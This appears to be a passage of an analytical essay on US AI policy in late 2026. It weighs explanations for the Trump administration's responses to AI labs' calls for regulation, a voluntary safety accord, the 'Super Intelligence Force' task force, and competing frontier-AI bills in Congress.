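The September call is the clearest evidence against the simple industry explanation. If companies get the AI policy they ask for, the White House should have acted on a request from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it did not act quickly. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described their warnings as running into "political intransigence" in Washington. A defender of the industry explanation can reply that the labs were only part of the industry. Nvidia sells more chips when its customers build faster, and Huang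 was the executive Trump chose to phone. This reply preserves the explanation but changes it to a claim about which executives can influence the president.

Trump's and Sacks's objections conflict, because Trump suggested the rules would ruin the labs and Sacks suggested they would protect them. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks said the call looked like "regulatory capture", in which established companies seek rules that hold back newer rivals. He added that the labs were worried about being sued if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that any lab frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission. Since Trump and Sacks reached the same conclusion from opposite predictions, they probably held it before they made the predictions.

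As Sacks's last point implies, a lab can stop whenever it likes, but Amodei answered that a lab that stops alone loses its place to a competitor. This is the race argument applied to companies instead of countries, so anyone who thinks America would be foolish to slow down alone has some reason to accept the same logic for Anthropic.

### Xi's visit and the companies' accord

Amodei had proposed talking to China, and Xi Jinping's planned visit to the United States that month offered an early chance to do so. If Trump refused to slow down only because China would not, he had a reason to find out whether Xi would accept an agreement that inspectors could verify. In late September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold's opinion column *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) argued that this set him apart even from Xi. By 2 October, Trump had rejected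 calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at the summit, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

His refusal suggests that he did not oppose restraint only because China would not restrain itself. A China hawk can reply that the leading country has more to lose from a joint slowdown and that China's promises would be hard to verify. Both are serious objections to signing a deal, though they give less reason to avoid exploring one.

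Trump's belief about the danger explains the refusal better. A promise of restraint is valuable only if racing is dangerous, so a president who calls the danger a hoax would see little to gain from negotiating. On this reading, China mattered to his decision only because he had already dismissed the risk, as people who oppose slowing AI on principle had been telling him to do.

At the end of September, the leaders of six large American technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration that relies heavily on companies to police themselves. Its officials argue that outside audits and direct reports to company boards can rival government oversight, because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors. This approach works best for companies with public shareholders and for risks that affect their share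 price. It does less to protect people who own no shares from harm caused by a model.

The industry explanation would predict the accord, since the companies got to make promises instead of obeying a law. But the accord gave some of them less than they wanted. Amodei had asked for standards that governments would coordinate, and Anthropic had said since June that it favored a legal power to block unsafe models. Accelerationists could be happier with the outcome than Anthropic, because a voluntary accord doesn't force anyone to slow down.

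### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, a week after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. It had 120 days to finish, so its recommendations should come in February 2027. The task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

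Trump's Super Intelligence Force has no authority from Congress (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

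Clayton also took over Sacks's informal title of AI czar. This appointment favors the security explanation most, because the job passed from a technology investor to the head of the intelligence agencies. But Clayton is also a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term, so he suited an administration that hoped securities law would keep AI companies honest. Kupor had been a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, so his appointment kept a link to the accelerationists' most important investors.

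Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including voluntary reviews, which the government had by then used for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sacks and Michael were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. The factions did not follow departmental lines, since Bessent, whose job is the economy, wanted more oversight than Michael, whose job is defense. Michael is the best example from 2026 for the merger explanation, because he held a security post and opposed restraint much as an accelerationist would. But a merger should have left few disputes, and Curi describes the factions as fiercely divided.

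Kupor told Curi that "we need to win" and that there was "no daylight" between Trump and anyone else on that goal. He opposed detailed legislation because the technology changes so fast that fixed rules would soon have unintended effects. This is close to the e/acc founders' argument that regulators work from models too simple for a chaotic system, though many people who have never heard of e/acc say the same about technology law. Kupor did expect some regulation, and he thought the task force might divide it among existing agencies.

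In mid-October the task force told the labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Twenty-one months earlier Trump had ended a duty to report safety tests. The new demand had no statute behind it, and it covered things that had already gone wrong rather than tests done beforehand. Still, an administration that objected to reporting on principle seems unlikely to have made it. The demand fits better with officials who had objected to Biden's program in particular, or who had seen no danger in 2025 and now did.

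### The proposals of the last weeks of 2026

Some labs now wanted Congress to act, so their opponents had specific proposals to criticize. A bill drafted by Anthropic leaked in October, and the reaction put the company on the defensive, according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The bill treated a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

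He had a point about the threshold, which was a tenth of the one in Biden's order and only about three times the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3. At the chip rental prices DeepSeek assumed in its own accounting, a training run of that size would have cost roughly $17 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If computation were the only test, the law would cover more companies every year. But Congress could fix this by raising the threshold as chips get cheaper, so the problem is a reason to amend the bill rather than to reject all binding rules.

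On 30 November Amodei published his own proposals in a letter, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The race argument applies more strongly to this wait than to anything Biden did, because each such model would add another delay. Amodei still opposed a general pause. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, counted five kinds of regulation among the proposals and reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

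Axios reported in December that Sacks had again called this "regulatory capture". The charge is a version of the industry explanation, except that the companies now profit from strict rules instead of light ones. An explanation that covers both cases can fit any request a company makes, unless its proponents specify in advance which rules would help which company. Compulsory audits might help Anthropic, since a large lab can afford them more easily than a start-up can. The waiting period would do the opposite, because it would most often bind the labs with the strongest models and give those behind time to catch up. The charge is therefore plausible for parts of the plan, such as the audits, but unconvincing for the waiting period, which is the most important part.

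Other executives had also changed their positions. On the day Amodei published his letter, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. Fifteen months earlier, Brockman had helped start Leading the Future, the fund that opposes candidates who favor strict AI rules. If the 2025 turn toward deregulation had depended on the labs' wishes, changes of mind like Brockman's should have begun to reverse it.

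Policy did change somewhat. By 4 December the task force had set a 31 December deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Officials had already favored outside audits in early October, before the November letters, so the labs' change of mind is only one possible cause. Others are the midterm elections, since voters of both parties favored safety testing, and alarm over Mythos. The task force has no statute to enforce the deadline, but the labs had seen in June that the government could use another law when it wanted to.

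Three bills in Congress would replace such improvised demands. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stricter state laws in place. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two House Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the labs and could limit how fast a model's abilities grow, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

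Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, Sacks's reported warning in May that voluntary reviews would become licensing was a good prediction, since within seven months Schiff was trying to make that change. Accelerationists can cite this as proof that they were right to resist even voluntary reviews. Defenders of the security explanation can answer that Trump's officials took the stronger measures, including the June controls and the delay of GPT-5.6, because of what the models could do, and that they would have needed some way to respond even if Trump had never signed the order.
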